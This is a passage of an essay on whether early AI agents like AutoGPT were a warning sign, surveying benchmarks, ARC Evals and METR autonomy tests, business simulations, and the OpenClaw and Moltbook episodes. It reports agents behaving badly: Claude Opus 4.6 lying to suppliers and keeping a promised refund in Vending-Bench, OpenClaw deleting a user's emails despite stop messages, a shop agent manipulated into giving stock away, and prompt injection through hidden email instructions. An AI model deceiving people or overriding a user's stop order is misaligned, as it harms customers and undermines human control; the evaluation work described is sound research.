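Reviews and complaints are a haphazard sample, but two groups of researchers measured such agents properly in 2023. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier et al., 2023) introduced 466 questions that are simple but tedious for people, each with one short correct answer. One of the GAIA researchers worked for AutoGPT, so the team had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

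Each question's difficulty level depends roughly on how many steps and tools a person needs to answer it. One easy question is how many patients enrolled in a particular acne trial, according to a US government website. The person who wrote it took eight minutes to find the answer. A hard one starts with a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the one who looks smaller, find his astronaut training group, and work out which member of that group spent the least time in space.

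| Share of questions answered correctly | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| AutoGPT running on GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

AutoGPT's percentages work out to 22 correct answers out of 466, 21 on the easiest questions and one on a middle-level question. GPT-4 alone averaged about 20 without being able to look anything up, so AutoGPT's scaffold added about two correct answers. AutoGPT was also slow, averaging 7.6 minutes per easy question, compared with 11 seconds for GPT-4 and 6.8 minutes for a person.

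The third row of the table makes it hard to generalize from AutoGPT's results. The same base model answered about 68 questions, three times as many as AutoGPT, when the researchers gave it suitable plugins (add-on tools for tasks such as browsing and calculation). That is a best case, because a person picked the tools to suit each question. Still, the model had the ability, and AutoGPT mostly failed to use it. Mialon and colleagues suspected that AutoGPT's prompts and settings were partly responsible and wanted someone to test it again. Their results are therefore good evidence that AutoGPT was a poor scaffold, but much weaker evidence about what a better one could have done with GPT-4. The best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which used a newer model and a different scaffold, scored 64.8% on the public portion of the questions.

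*GAIA* also measures usefulness more than danger. Its questions never require an agent to post, buy or book anything.

### Tests of whether an agent could survive alone

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues came closer to measuring danger in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). They worked at ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's testing team, which later became the separate organisation METR. They wanted to know how far agents were from being able to make money, buy computing power, install copies of themselves, and change their approach when something failed.

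They built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, meant to be about as good as the ones the public could use. Each attempted twelve tasks, ranging from finding a password in a set of files to stealing a student's login details with a fake email (the student had agreed to this). A person watched every run and intercepted anything that could do harm. If the model refused a task, this person replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to make a plan, because the test was about the agents' abilities, not their willingness.

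Nine of the 48 runs succeeded. All four agents found the password. Two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election result on Wikipedia, and one listed the most-read BBC articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks.

In the attempt at the fake email, the agent made a sensible plan but carried it out badly. It planned to research the student, write a personal message, copy the university's login page and put the copy online. But it researched someone else with the same name and wrote a fluent invitation based on that person's interests. Instead of copying the login page, it wrote a summary of the page and built a new one from the summary, which looked nothing like the original. It tried to sign up with two hosting companies using a made-up email address, and repeatedly clicked the wrong part of the second company's form. The run included more than a hundred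 actions, and the testers had to override ten refusals.

Another agent had to make sure that its scaffold would restart if it stopped. It guessed wrong about where the scaffold was stored and wrote a script that relied on that guess. To test the script, it tried to shut the scaffold down. This would have switched off the agent itself if the testers had not replaced the scaffold with a dummy.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to survive on their own, and that casual users were highly unlikely to build one that came close using the same models. This is the best evidence that nobody needed to fear ChaosGPT. But they warned that their tests couldn't rule out danger from agents in the near future, partly because small changes seemed to matter. The released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an early version, although OpenAI had trained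 it to be helpful and harmless, not to survive on its own.

The agents' poor performance certainly helped to prevent them from working as a fire alarm. Anyone who felt nervous could download the program, watch it get stuck in loops and feel better, and anyone who wanted to mock the nervous had plenty of examples. But poor performance alone doesn't show that the agents weren't a fire alarm, because an early warning of dangerous agents would also have consisted of agents too weak to be dangerous. People who accept only a capable agent as a warning would get almost no lead time. The important question is how fast the failures go away, which nobody could determine from a single set of results from 2023.

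### A hundred thousand stars

GitHub users can star a project to both like and bookmark it. According to the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars on 21 April 2023, about three weeks after its release, while BabyAGI had 12,000. Chen's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* noted that AutoGPT had more stars than Python, the programming language it was written in. A speaker at an AI Engineer conference later called AutoGPT the fastest project to reach 100,000 stars.

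Posts about auto-prompting agents also showed how excited people were. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* called autonomous agents the fifth "killer app" of the new AI, after tools for writing, art, office work and conversation. Some people implied that AutoGPT was already AGI. Aleksa Gordić, a former DeepMind researcher whom Chatterjee quotes, found AutoGPT exciting but thought some of its promoters were hyping it so hard that they were "basically lying".

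Many people star GitHub projects they haven't used. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (Borges and Valente, 2018) surveyed people who had recently starred popular projects. Of the 791 who answered, 52.5% said they liked the project, 51.1% wanted to find it again later, and only 36.7% had used it or were using it. (People could give more than one reason.) If the same held for AutoGPT, about 37,000 of the first 100,000 people who starred it had run it. The true number was probably lower, because half the projects in the study were at least three and a half years old, and people had had much longer to try them.

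On the other side, *On the Popularity of GitHub Applications* (2015) found that projects with more stars also tended to get more real use by other programs. This is a reason to take stars seriously when comparing ordinary projects, but it helps less with a program that became famous in a fortnight, since fame can bring in stars long before anyone knows whether the program works. Borges and Valente found that 73% of developers consider the number of stars before using or contributing to a project, so early attention brings more attention. AutoGPT gained over 4,500 stars a day in its first three weeks, then about 300 a day from April to October, when it had about 150,000 in total.

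Usage data would have been far more informative than the star count. A hundred thousand stars could have come from people who relied on the program every day or from people who gave up after one evening, and the reviews suggest the second is closer to the truth. OpenAI, which handled most of the calls, could have counted how many people were still running agents a month after their first attempt. A survey of completed runs could have shown how often agents reached their goals, how much help they needed, and whether the results were worth the bill. It would also have helped to know how many people turned off step-by-step approval.

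The agents' popularity did show how badly people wanted them, which is why Zvi thought nobody could stop them from being built. A fire alarm also needs an audience, and the star count was public, so every programmer who saw it knew that thousands of others had seen it too. This created something like common knowledge, but of excitement. Programmers could learn from the count that it was now respectable to build agents, but not whether it was respectable to be afraid of them.

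### A program that anyone could have expected

Once GPT-4 existed, somebody was going to put it in a loop. Zvi noticed that, as usual, some people were surprised by the new agents and others called them inevitable, and the second group had a good case. OpenAI had published a model trained to search the web in 2021. LangChain, a toolkit for building such programs, dates from October 2022. OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, a week before AutoGPT. In the same week as Zvi's post, researchers from Stanford and Google described a simulated town in which 25 characters, each run by a language model wrapped in similar code, remembered events and planned their days. ARC had put GPT-4 in a simple loop before the public could use it. Kinniment and colleagues wrote that people had already explored variants of the design extensively, and they claimed no credit for their own.

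A sign that was almost bound to appear whether danger was near or far has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate.

How well the agent worked was better evidence, because it was harder to predict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thought there was a 10% chance that danger was near, and that a scaffold built in a weekend had a 20% chance of working well if danger was near and a 5% chance if it wasn't. Success would have raised the observer's 10% to about 31%. The agent actually failed, which had an 80% chance of happening if danger was near and a 95% chance if it wasn't, so the 10% should have fallen to about 8.6%. On these assumptions, a well-informed observer should have been slightly less worried about the near future after April 2023 than before.

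Few of the people who called auto-prompting agents inevitable seem to have written down that prediction in advance, and it is easier to call something inevitable after it has happened. Even Herd, who had expected such programs, was surprised by how little work the first ones took.

People who had taken comfort in models that only answer questions were right to change their minds, since what specialists already knew was new evidence to them. Even for specialists, predictability is not very comforting, because it means the evidence came earlier without making it any weaker. If AutoGPT followed more or less automatically from GPT-4, anyone who found such agents worrying should have started to worry when GPT-4 was released on 14 March.

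A fire alarm doesn't need to be a surprise. Even a drill that everyone expects will empty an office if people have agreed what to do when the bell rings. In April 2023, there was no such agreement about how to respond to a warning about AI.

### The parts that Constantin thought were missing

Sarah Constantin's April 2023 essay *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer* made a more ambitious argument. According to Zvi, she agreed that a sufficiently powerful AI with its own goals was physically possible, could wipe out humanity, and would be very hard to stop once it existed. But she didn't expect anyone to build one in the 2020s, and probably not in the 2030s. She argued that language models lacked two things a dangerous agent would need, and that wrapping code around them wouldn't supply either.

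One was a causal model of the world. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, but pushing the needle down won't make it rain. A system that has learned only correlations can predict the weather from the needle, but an agent trying to change the weather also has to know which of its possible actions would affect it.

The other was a goal that survives changes in how the agent represents the world (its ontology). Suppose an agent's goal is to make its owner rich, and it represents wealth as the number on a bank's web page. Then it learns about inflation, or discovers that the page is fake. A person would see that the number was only a stand-in and would pursue real wealth. An agent without a robust goal might keep trying to raise the number, or might be left with no goal. A dangerous AI would have to keep its goal through many such discoveries, including discoveries about itself. It can't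 protect itself from being switched off unless it recognises which program on which computer to protect.

She also distinguished between following familiar scripts, which people do much of the time, and stopping to look at the situation and think of something new, which they do occasionally. An agent built from a language model might become very good at following scripts, which covers most paid work, and so be extremely valuable without ever being able to surprise anyone.

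Zvi admired the essay and wished he found it convincing. He agreed that AutoGPT lacked robust goals and thought this might be its fatal weakness. But people's goals aren't perfectly robust either, and he expected that scaffolds could bring an agent up to the human level, though it would take the whole internet years of tinkering. He also couldn't see how a working model of the world could leave out causality, so he expected AI to pick it up as its world models improved, without anybody adding it on purpose.

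The METR tests partly support each of them. An agent that tries to shut down its own scaffold has a very poor idea of what it is, as Constantin would have predicted. The testers repeatedly found this kind of confusion, such as agents handing jobs to helpers without the passwords the helpers would need. But Kinniment and colleagues thought that the repetitive loops might depend on small changes to the model's settings, its training or the scaffold, and tinkering solves that sort of problem.

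Constantin and Zvi disagreed most sharply about the financial incentives to supply the missing parts. Constantin thought they were fairly weak. The AI industry was doing well by making its models bigger, and she assumed that researchers who tried something very different would ruin their careers. She thought the dangerous advance would have to come from a rare dreamer willing to work for years without recognition. Zvi thought the payoff was too obvious for people to miss.

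About a year later, Constantin wrote in *Rethinking AI* that she no longer stood by the essay as written, and she largely conceded this point. She had been sure that nobody would pay to train robots with AI, since they could make easier money from chatbots. Then a robot company raised $675 million. She now thought that individual people may be lazy and conventional, but the exceptions win when there is a huge amount of money for whoever builds the most powerful technology. She expected the industry to eventually create minds as intelligent as ours in every sense.

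She still thought there was something special about pursuing goals, perhaps including an awareness of one's own existence, and that no current model had it. So the parts may have been missing in 2023, and their absence is the best reason anyone gave for thinking that danger was far off. But her dates assumed that nobody would try very hard to supply them, and she was soon persuaded that people would. What agents have done since then is a better test of the view she kept than either essay.

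### Crying wolf

If safety advocates had treated AutoGPT as a fire alarm, they would have told politicians and journalists that it was time to act. The journalists would have tried the program and found that it couldn't write five tutorials in a row, and fewer people would have listened to the next warning. Chatterjee made a similar complaint about the enthusiasts, whose early hype she thought could do more harm than good.

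Studies of warning fatigue in weather warnings have had mixed results. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares parts of the United States where different shares of tornado warnings were false. Similar tornadoes killed an estimated 12% to 29% more people where that share was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between places). This is the strongest evidence for warning fatigue because it is based on deaths rather than questionnaire answers. But places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways the analysis missed.

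Hurricanes seem to be different. For *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) interviewed residents of the Carolina coast after two hurricanes led to evacuation orders within a few months in 1996. They found that an earlier false alarm played little part in whether people left the next time. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which volunteers decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes wrong. A very high rate of false alarms led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no clear difference. Telling people the probability of frost helped more.

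One mistaken alarm about AI is more like the hurricane than the tornadoes, which produce warnings year after year, so there is reason to doubt that AutoGPT alone could have used up much credibility. But acting on a warning about AI requires far more than spending an evening in the basement, so people have more reason to find an excuse to ignore the next one. AI had also become a subject on which people take sides, and opponents keep track of failed predictions in a way that people who receive weather warnings don't.

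How much this matters depends on how large the fatigue is. Suppose advocates think there is a 2% chance that a sign like AutoGPT is the last useful warning, and that people will act on any given alarm half the time. Sounding the alarm now then adds one percentage point to the chance of timely action. If a false alarm would reduce the chance that people act on a later warning from 50% to 40%, the loss in the other 98% of cases lowers the overall chance by nearly ten points, and the advocates should keep quiet. If it would reduce the chance only to 49%, the gain and the loss are about equal. The weather studies don't show which of these is closer for AI.

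Safety advocates could avoid most of this damage to their credibility by saying that programs like this would become dangerous as the models improved, which is roughly what Zvi and Herd said. That claim couldn't be disproved within a week, whereas anyone could check in an afternoon that "this program is dangerous" was false. As with the frost, giving a probability is safer than simply sounding an alarm. But a careful warning about a few years' time leaves everyone free to disagree, so it works as smoke rather than as a fire alarm. In April 2023, advocates would have struggled to create a fire alarm and protect their credibility at the same time.

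### Not an alarm, but still a sign

The most direct reason to deny that these agents were a fire alarm is that people didn't respond to them as one. Worry about AI became more respectable that spring, but GPT-4 and the standing of the people who signed public warnings explain the change better than AutoGPT does, much as Grace's account of alarms would suggest. The open letter asking laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 was dated 22 March, before AutoGPT existed. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and it didn't mention agents.

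These arguments do not show that danger was far away. An agent can be useless, overpraised and entirely predictable and still be an early form of something that will do great harm. Worry about false alarms is a reason to word warnings carefully, whether or not the danger is real. Only Constantin's argument and, to a lesser extent, the poor test results bear on how near the danger was, and Constantin withdrew part of her argument within about a year.

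Kinniment and colleagues saw their agents fail, but they still wanted developers to run such tests repeatedly while training the next generation of models, rather than rely on results from the last one. The next generation might use a hundred times as much effective computing power.

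## What agents have been able to do since 2023

The agents of late 2026 run on much the same loop as AutoGPT, but they can finish software tasks that take a skilled person about a week. In 2023 nobody knew whether agents would improve much, or whether any improvement would come mainly from better scaffolds or better base models. Better scaffolds helped from the start, but agents became dependable enough for much real work only around 2025, after developers changed how they trained the models.

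### Changing one part at a time

The simplest way to find out whether the model or the software around it held an agent back is to keep one fixed and change the other. GAIA partly did this in 2023, reporting that GPT-4 answered three times as many questions with well-chosen plugins as inside AutoGPT. Programming offers a cleaner comparison. In SWE-bench, a test that researchers at Princeton drew from real software projects, an AI has to fix a reported bug so that the project's own tests pass. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 1.3% of the bugs when the researchers showed it some relevant files and asked for a solution in one go. In 2024 they put the same model inside SWE-agent, a scaffold that let it search the project, edit files and run code, and it fixed 12.5%.

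Zvi was right that GPT-4 had an agent overhang, since a better scaffold multiplied its score by more than nine. But the agent still failed on seven out of eight bugs. The gain was enough to interest programmers, but nowhere near enough to make GPT-4 dangerous.

Members of the same team later tried the reverse, keeping the scaffold the same and changing the model. Their mini-SWE-agent has about 100 lines of code, roughly as many as BabyAGI, and does little except let the model run commands in a terminal. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it fixed about 22% of an easier, hand-checked set of bugs. With Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, it fixed about 65%. Some of the gain may come from memorization, because the projects are public and the newer model could have seen more of the solutions in training. Even so, a scaffold as crude as the ones people laughed at in 2023 was enough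 for a better model to fix most of the bugs.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that programming agents changed dramatically between April and December 2025, and that much of the change came from the scaffolds most programmers used, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, rather than from better models. METR tried both scaffolds in February 2026, and neither did clearly better than METR's own simpler scaffolds with the same models. The argument and the test results can both be true, because METR's tasks come already set up with clear instructions, while a programmer at work has to get the agent to the right files with the right permissions, which a good scaffold makes much easier.

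### Why small errors used to ruin long runs

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time. At 99.5% per step it completes the same task about 90% of the time. Another way to see the difference is to ask how long a task can be before the agent fails half the time. For a reliability of p per step, the answer is

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

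which gives between 13 and 14 steps at 95%, and 138 steps at 99.5%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

Repairing mistakes works just as well as avoiding them. Suppose the agent still makes a mistake on 5% of steps but catches and fixes half of its mistakes. It then completes the 20-step task about 60% of the time. If it fixes nine in ten, it is back to 90%, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes.

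GPT-4 was bad at this, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a good explanation in a 2025 article for his newsletter, Understanding AI, titled *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*. He compares BabyAGI and AutoGPT with an older experiment in which the researcher Stéphane Ross trained a neural network to drive in a racing game by imitating his own driving. The network kept leaving the track. Ross drove well, so his examples included hardly any cases of a car in trouble. When the network drifted slightly, it had few examples of how to recover, so it made a worse mistake and drifted further. A model trained mostly to imitate finished human text has a similar gap, because people rarely publish their mistakes and how they corrected them.

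Ross's remedy was to let the network drive while he recorded what he would have done from wherever it ended up. AI companies found another remedy, reinforcement learning, which doesn't need an expert to supply the right actions. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks whether each attempt succeeded, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. An attempt still counts as a success if the model makes a mistake but recovers, so the model learns to detect and recover from mistakes.

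According to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, models trained this way on mathematics and programming puzzles began breaking problems into intermediate steps and going back and forth between approaches, though nobody had shown them how. AutoGPT's prompts had included headings such as "reasoning" to produce the same behaviour. Karpathy adds that the new training improved models so much for its cost that companies diverted to it computing power they had meant for ordinary training. OpenAI released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, about seventeen months after AutoGPT.

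### How METR measures progress

METR proposed a common scale for agents in March 2025. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR fits a curve to the results:

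chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's time horizon, and b sets how steeply the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If b is 1 and the horizon is eight hours, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task.

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It doesn't mean that an agent can replace someone for a day. METR's professionals start each task without knowing the project, so its eight-hour tasks are what a new contractor could do in eight hours, and an employee who already knows the project might need much less time.

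Small errors that add up over many steps explain only part of why agents fail at long tasks. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures came only from a small chance of error at each step, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results. So GPT-5 could not do some of the tasks at all, and greater reliability on the steps it could do wouldn't have helped with those.

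### From five minutes to a working week

| Base model | Release | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results, on a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra comes from The Information's coverage, as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Going from five minutes to 40 hours is a 480-fold increase, or about nine doublings in roughly three and a half years.

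The pace has also picked up. METR first estimated the doubling time at about seven months. In January 2026 it estimated a little over four months for the period since 2023, and the November coverage gives 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, had already calculated a tenfold yearly rate early in 2026. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies could no longer expand it so quickly, but there was no sign of a slowdown as of November.

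Even professional forecasters who followed these numbers underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be above 40. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecasts much too conservative. If the figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, it was near the top of her range some months before the end of the year, though on different tasks.

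### How far to trust the numbers

Each estimate is rough. Cotra, who now works at METR, gives the 95% range for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and the best agents could do most of the tasks it had. In January, METR (2026) had expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. In March, METR (2026) noted that the choice of tasks alone often leaves an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. It came to mark any figure above 16 hours on that set as unreliable.

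The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for errors in how long the tasks took people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the variation between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. He couldn't test for one bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

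The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon of five minutes falls in the range where difficulty hardly changes, so part of the growth since 2023 was easy. The rest, from 30 minutes to a working week, was harder, and it was still an 80-fold increase.

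The most serious criticism of METR's measure concerns what its tasks leave out. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons that people extrapolate from the measure with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. By that ratio, a benchmark horizon of eight hours would correspond to about a quarter of an hour at OpenAI. Naam used extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, and a gap between benchmark tasks and office work doesn't make METR's chart wrong about the tasks it covers. But METR agrees with the main point. Its tasks have clear instructions and can be scored by computer, and it found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the quality of the work as a whole.

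METR's November update tested this gap by adding tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning helps explain the weakness, because it needs attempts that can be quickly and clearly judged right or wrong, and the choice of a good research direction can't be judged that way.

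This is somewhat reassuring about the risk of an agent with a grand strategy of its own, but less so about narrower dangers such as hacking. It is very easy to check whether a program has broken into a computer, so reinforcement learning can teach hacking for the same reason it can teach programming.

### Agents in business

Masad's test for an agent was whether it could make money. In 2025 the start-up Andon Labs built the best-known laboratory version, Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day in rent. It has to find suppliers by email, order stock and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, against $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model had some runs that collapsed. In one, Claude decided to close the business, saw that the $2 rent was still leaving its account each day, and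 tried to report a financial crime to the FBI.

These collapses did not seem to happen when the agent's memory filled up, which suggests that they had another cause. Typically the agent made a small mistake, such as believing that an order had arrived when it hadn't, and then built on it for the rest of the run. AutoGPT's users had seen similar failures.

Later models did much better in a harder version that lasts a simulated year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it turned $500 into about $8,000 on average. It promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, and it lied to suppliers about what their rivals were charging. Reader comments on Zvi's post had singled out profit by manipulating people as the alarming kind. This was a small example, though it happened in a simulation, and the agent may have known that. Andon Labs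 thought a good strategy could earn about $63,000, far more than Opus 4.6 made.

Running a real shop was harder. In spring 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs' staff supplied the business idea and the software and stocked the shelves, while Claude chose the goods, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, gave discounts to customers who asked for them, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells for $15. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

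Anthropic tried again later that year with newer models, and in most weeks the shop no longer lost money. Part of the improvement came from the scaffold, which now gave Claude proper records of customers and stock and required it to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Employees still kept it from acting on some bad ideas, including a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, which American law forbids. When The Wall Street Journal hosted a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters talked Claude into giving away stock, including a PlayStation, and the shop ended more than $1,000 in debt.

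In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 also gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts for a little over two weeks, with no person approving the trades. Two made a profit, the larger being 22%, and GPT-5 lost more than 60%. This is no evidence of skill, because if each model had an even chance of making a profit, at least two of the six would do so 89% of the time.

None of these agents passes Masad's test as Zvi framed it. The profitable ones ran in a simulation, relied on people to do the physical work and catch the worst mistakes, or may have been lucky. Agents are clearly getting closer to passing, but one that covers its own costs and could use the profits to grow would be different from a shop that is popular with Anthropic's staff.

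### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The spring of 2023 more or less repeated itself in January 2026. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had made an open agent called Clawdbot. After Anthropic objected that the name sounded like Claude, he renamed it twice, finally to OpenClaw. It runs on the user's own computer, connects to their email, calendar and files, and takes instructions by text message. It also starts itself at regular intervals to check for things to do. *From AutoGPT to OpenClaw*, an essay from that winter, reports that OpenClaw gained over 80,000 GitHub stars in days and that people were buying small Mac computers just to run it.

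The essay describes a 2026 case similar to the restaurant booking that AutoGPT apparently made for O'Dell in Lyon. Someone asked OpenClaw to reserve a table, and when the booking site had none free, the agent found and installed voice software, phoned the restaurant and got one. Other users described the features they wanted at bedtime and woke up to working code. These are anecdotes from enthusiasts, and the essay's author sells a more restricted kind of agent, but they fit METR's measurements far better than the boasts of 2023 fitted any evidence.

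The old faults also remained. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting them and continued despite her messages telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer to stop it by hand. She thought the scaffold had compressed the earlier conversation to make room for her large inbox and had lost the instruction to wait. The agent in the waterproof shoe example also had only the information its scaffold had saved, but it could not have deleted anyone's email.

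At the end of January, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post while people watched. Within days, posts appeared in which agents founded a religion about lobsters, complained about their owners and proposed a private language. In one post, an agent said it had spent $1,100 on computing in a day and couldn't remember why. Karpathy called Moltbook the most incredible "takeoff-adjacent" thing he had seen recently, meaning that it resembled the start of runaway growth in AI.

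People were behind much of this activity. The security company Wiz found that anyone could access Moltbook's database, which listed about 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million registered agents, or nearly 90 agents each. Moltbook didn't verify that posters were AIs. Harlan Stewart of MIRI looked into three widely shared screenshots of agents plotting to talk in private. Two led back to people promoting messaging apps for agents, and the third showed a post that didn't exist.

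*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), a study by Ning Li, used the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting on their own from agents prompted by people. OpenClaw wakes on a timer, so an agent left alone posts at regular intervals, and human intervention makes those intervals irregular. None of the episodes that made Moltbook famous could be traced to an account that was clearly running by itself. Even the posts of an unprompted agent may have imitated science fiction, since its training included many stories about AIs talking privately to each other.

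People then repeated the argument of 2023. Some saw a preview of losing control of AI, while others thought people were directing the agents. This time a MIRI employee did some of the debunking, which suggests that safety advocates had taken the worry about false alarms seriously. Trying AutoGPT had calmed nervous people, but trying OpenClaw was less reassuring because it often worked and had the user's passwords. The essay describes this as a change from "too weak to be useful" to "too powerful to be safe". "Too powerful to be safe" is a fair description of the ordinary security risk, because a stranger could take over an agent by hiding instructions in an email that it read. It would be an exaggeration if it meant that OpenClaw could have permanently escaped its owner's control, and no post on Moltbook was evidence of that.

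### Scoring the predictions of April 2023

Zvi ended his post on AutoGPT with a long list of predictions, which have held up better than he expected. He warned that most of them would look silly by the end of May.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents would stay limited and overhyped at first, without a string of major incidents or accomplishments | Right |
| The best early agents would do narrow tasks, with a lot of checking by people | Right |
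| Important economic effects would start with a model like GPT-4.5, or within about a year if that took long | Right about the model, too early on the date |
| Chatbots would start an agent when a request called for one | Right |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that an agent reads) would be a major problem | Right |
| Agents on GPT-5 would be much more robust | Right |
| Testers would find alarming abilities in a GPT-5-level model, and its developer would add safeguards, move the goalposts and release it | Partly right |
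| By the end of 2023, agents that nobody could shut down would be loose on the internet | Wrong |
| A popular online world full of AI characters would appear within a year, and many more in 2024 | Wrong |
| Such worlds would become the best-known use of virtual reality, which would grow greatly | Wrong |
| An agent would show that it could take over a virtual world | Undecided |
| Many people would let agents plan their days | Undecided |

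GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025. Programming agents became a serious business that year, although the abilities of the models behind them came more from reinforcement learning than from GPT-4.5. His fallback date of spring 2024 was about a year too early.

Zvi's prediction about testing is the hardest to score. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as highly capable in biology because it couldn't rule out that the model would help a novice make a weapon, and it released the model with extra safeguards. That is close to what Zvi described, but OpenAI's published framework already allowed a release on those terms, so it is hard to say that the company relaxed its rules for GPT-5. And METR, the successor to the testers he had in mind, examined whether the model could act dangerously on its own and judged this unlikely.

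Zvi's clearest wrong prediction, and the one that mattered most for whether these agents were an alarm, was that an agent would be running on the internet that nobody could switch off. There is no known case of this from 2023, and the security incidents of 2026 came far too late to make the prediction correct. The agents weren't good enough to keep themselves running, as the ARC Evals tests had found, and nearly all of them stopped when somebody stopped paying OpenAI. Zvi was seldom wrong about the direction of events, and when he was wrong, he had nearly always expected things too soon.

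Constantin forecast that dangerous agents would not arrive in the 2020s. The decade has three years left, so the forecast is undecided, but her reasons for it have held up less well. She had argued that language models lacked a causal model of the world, but an agent that spends the equivalent of days debugging has to guess what is causing a fault, change one thing and see what happens. That is hard to do well using only correlations, at least within software. A reader of her later essay compared language models to the part of the mind that can talk while half asleep but can't do arithmetic or write code. Today's models do arithmetic and write code better than most people.

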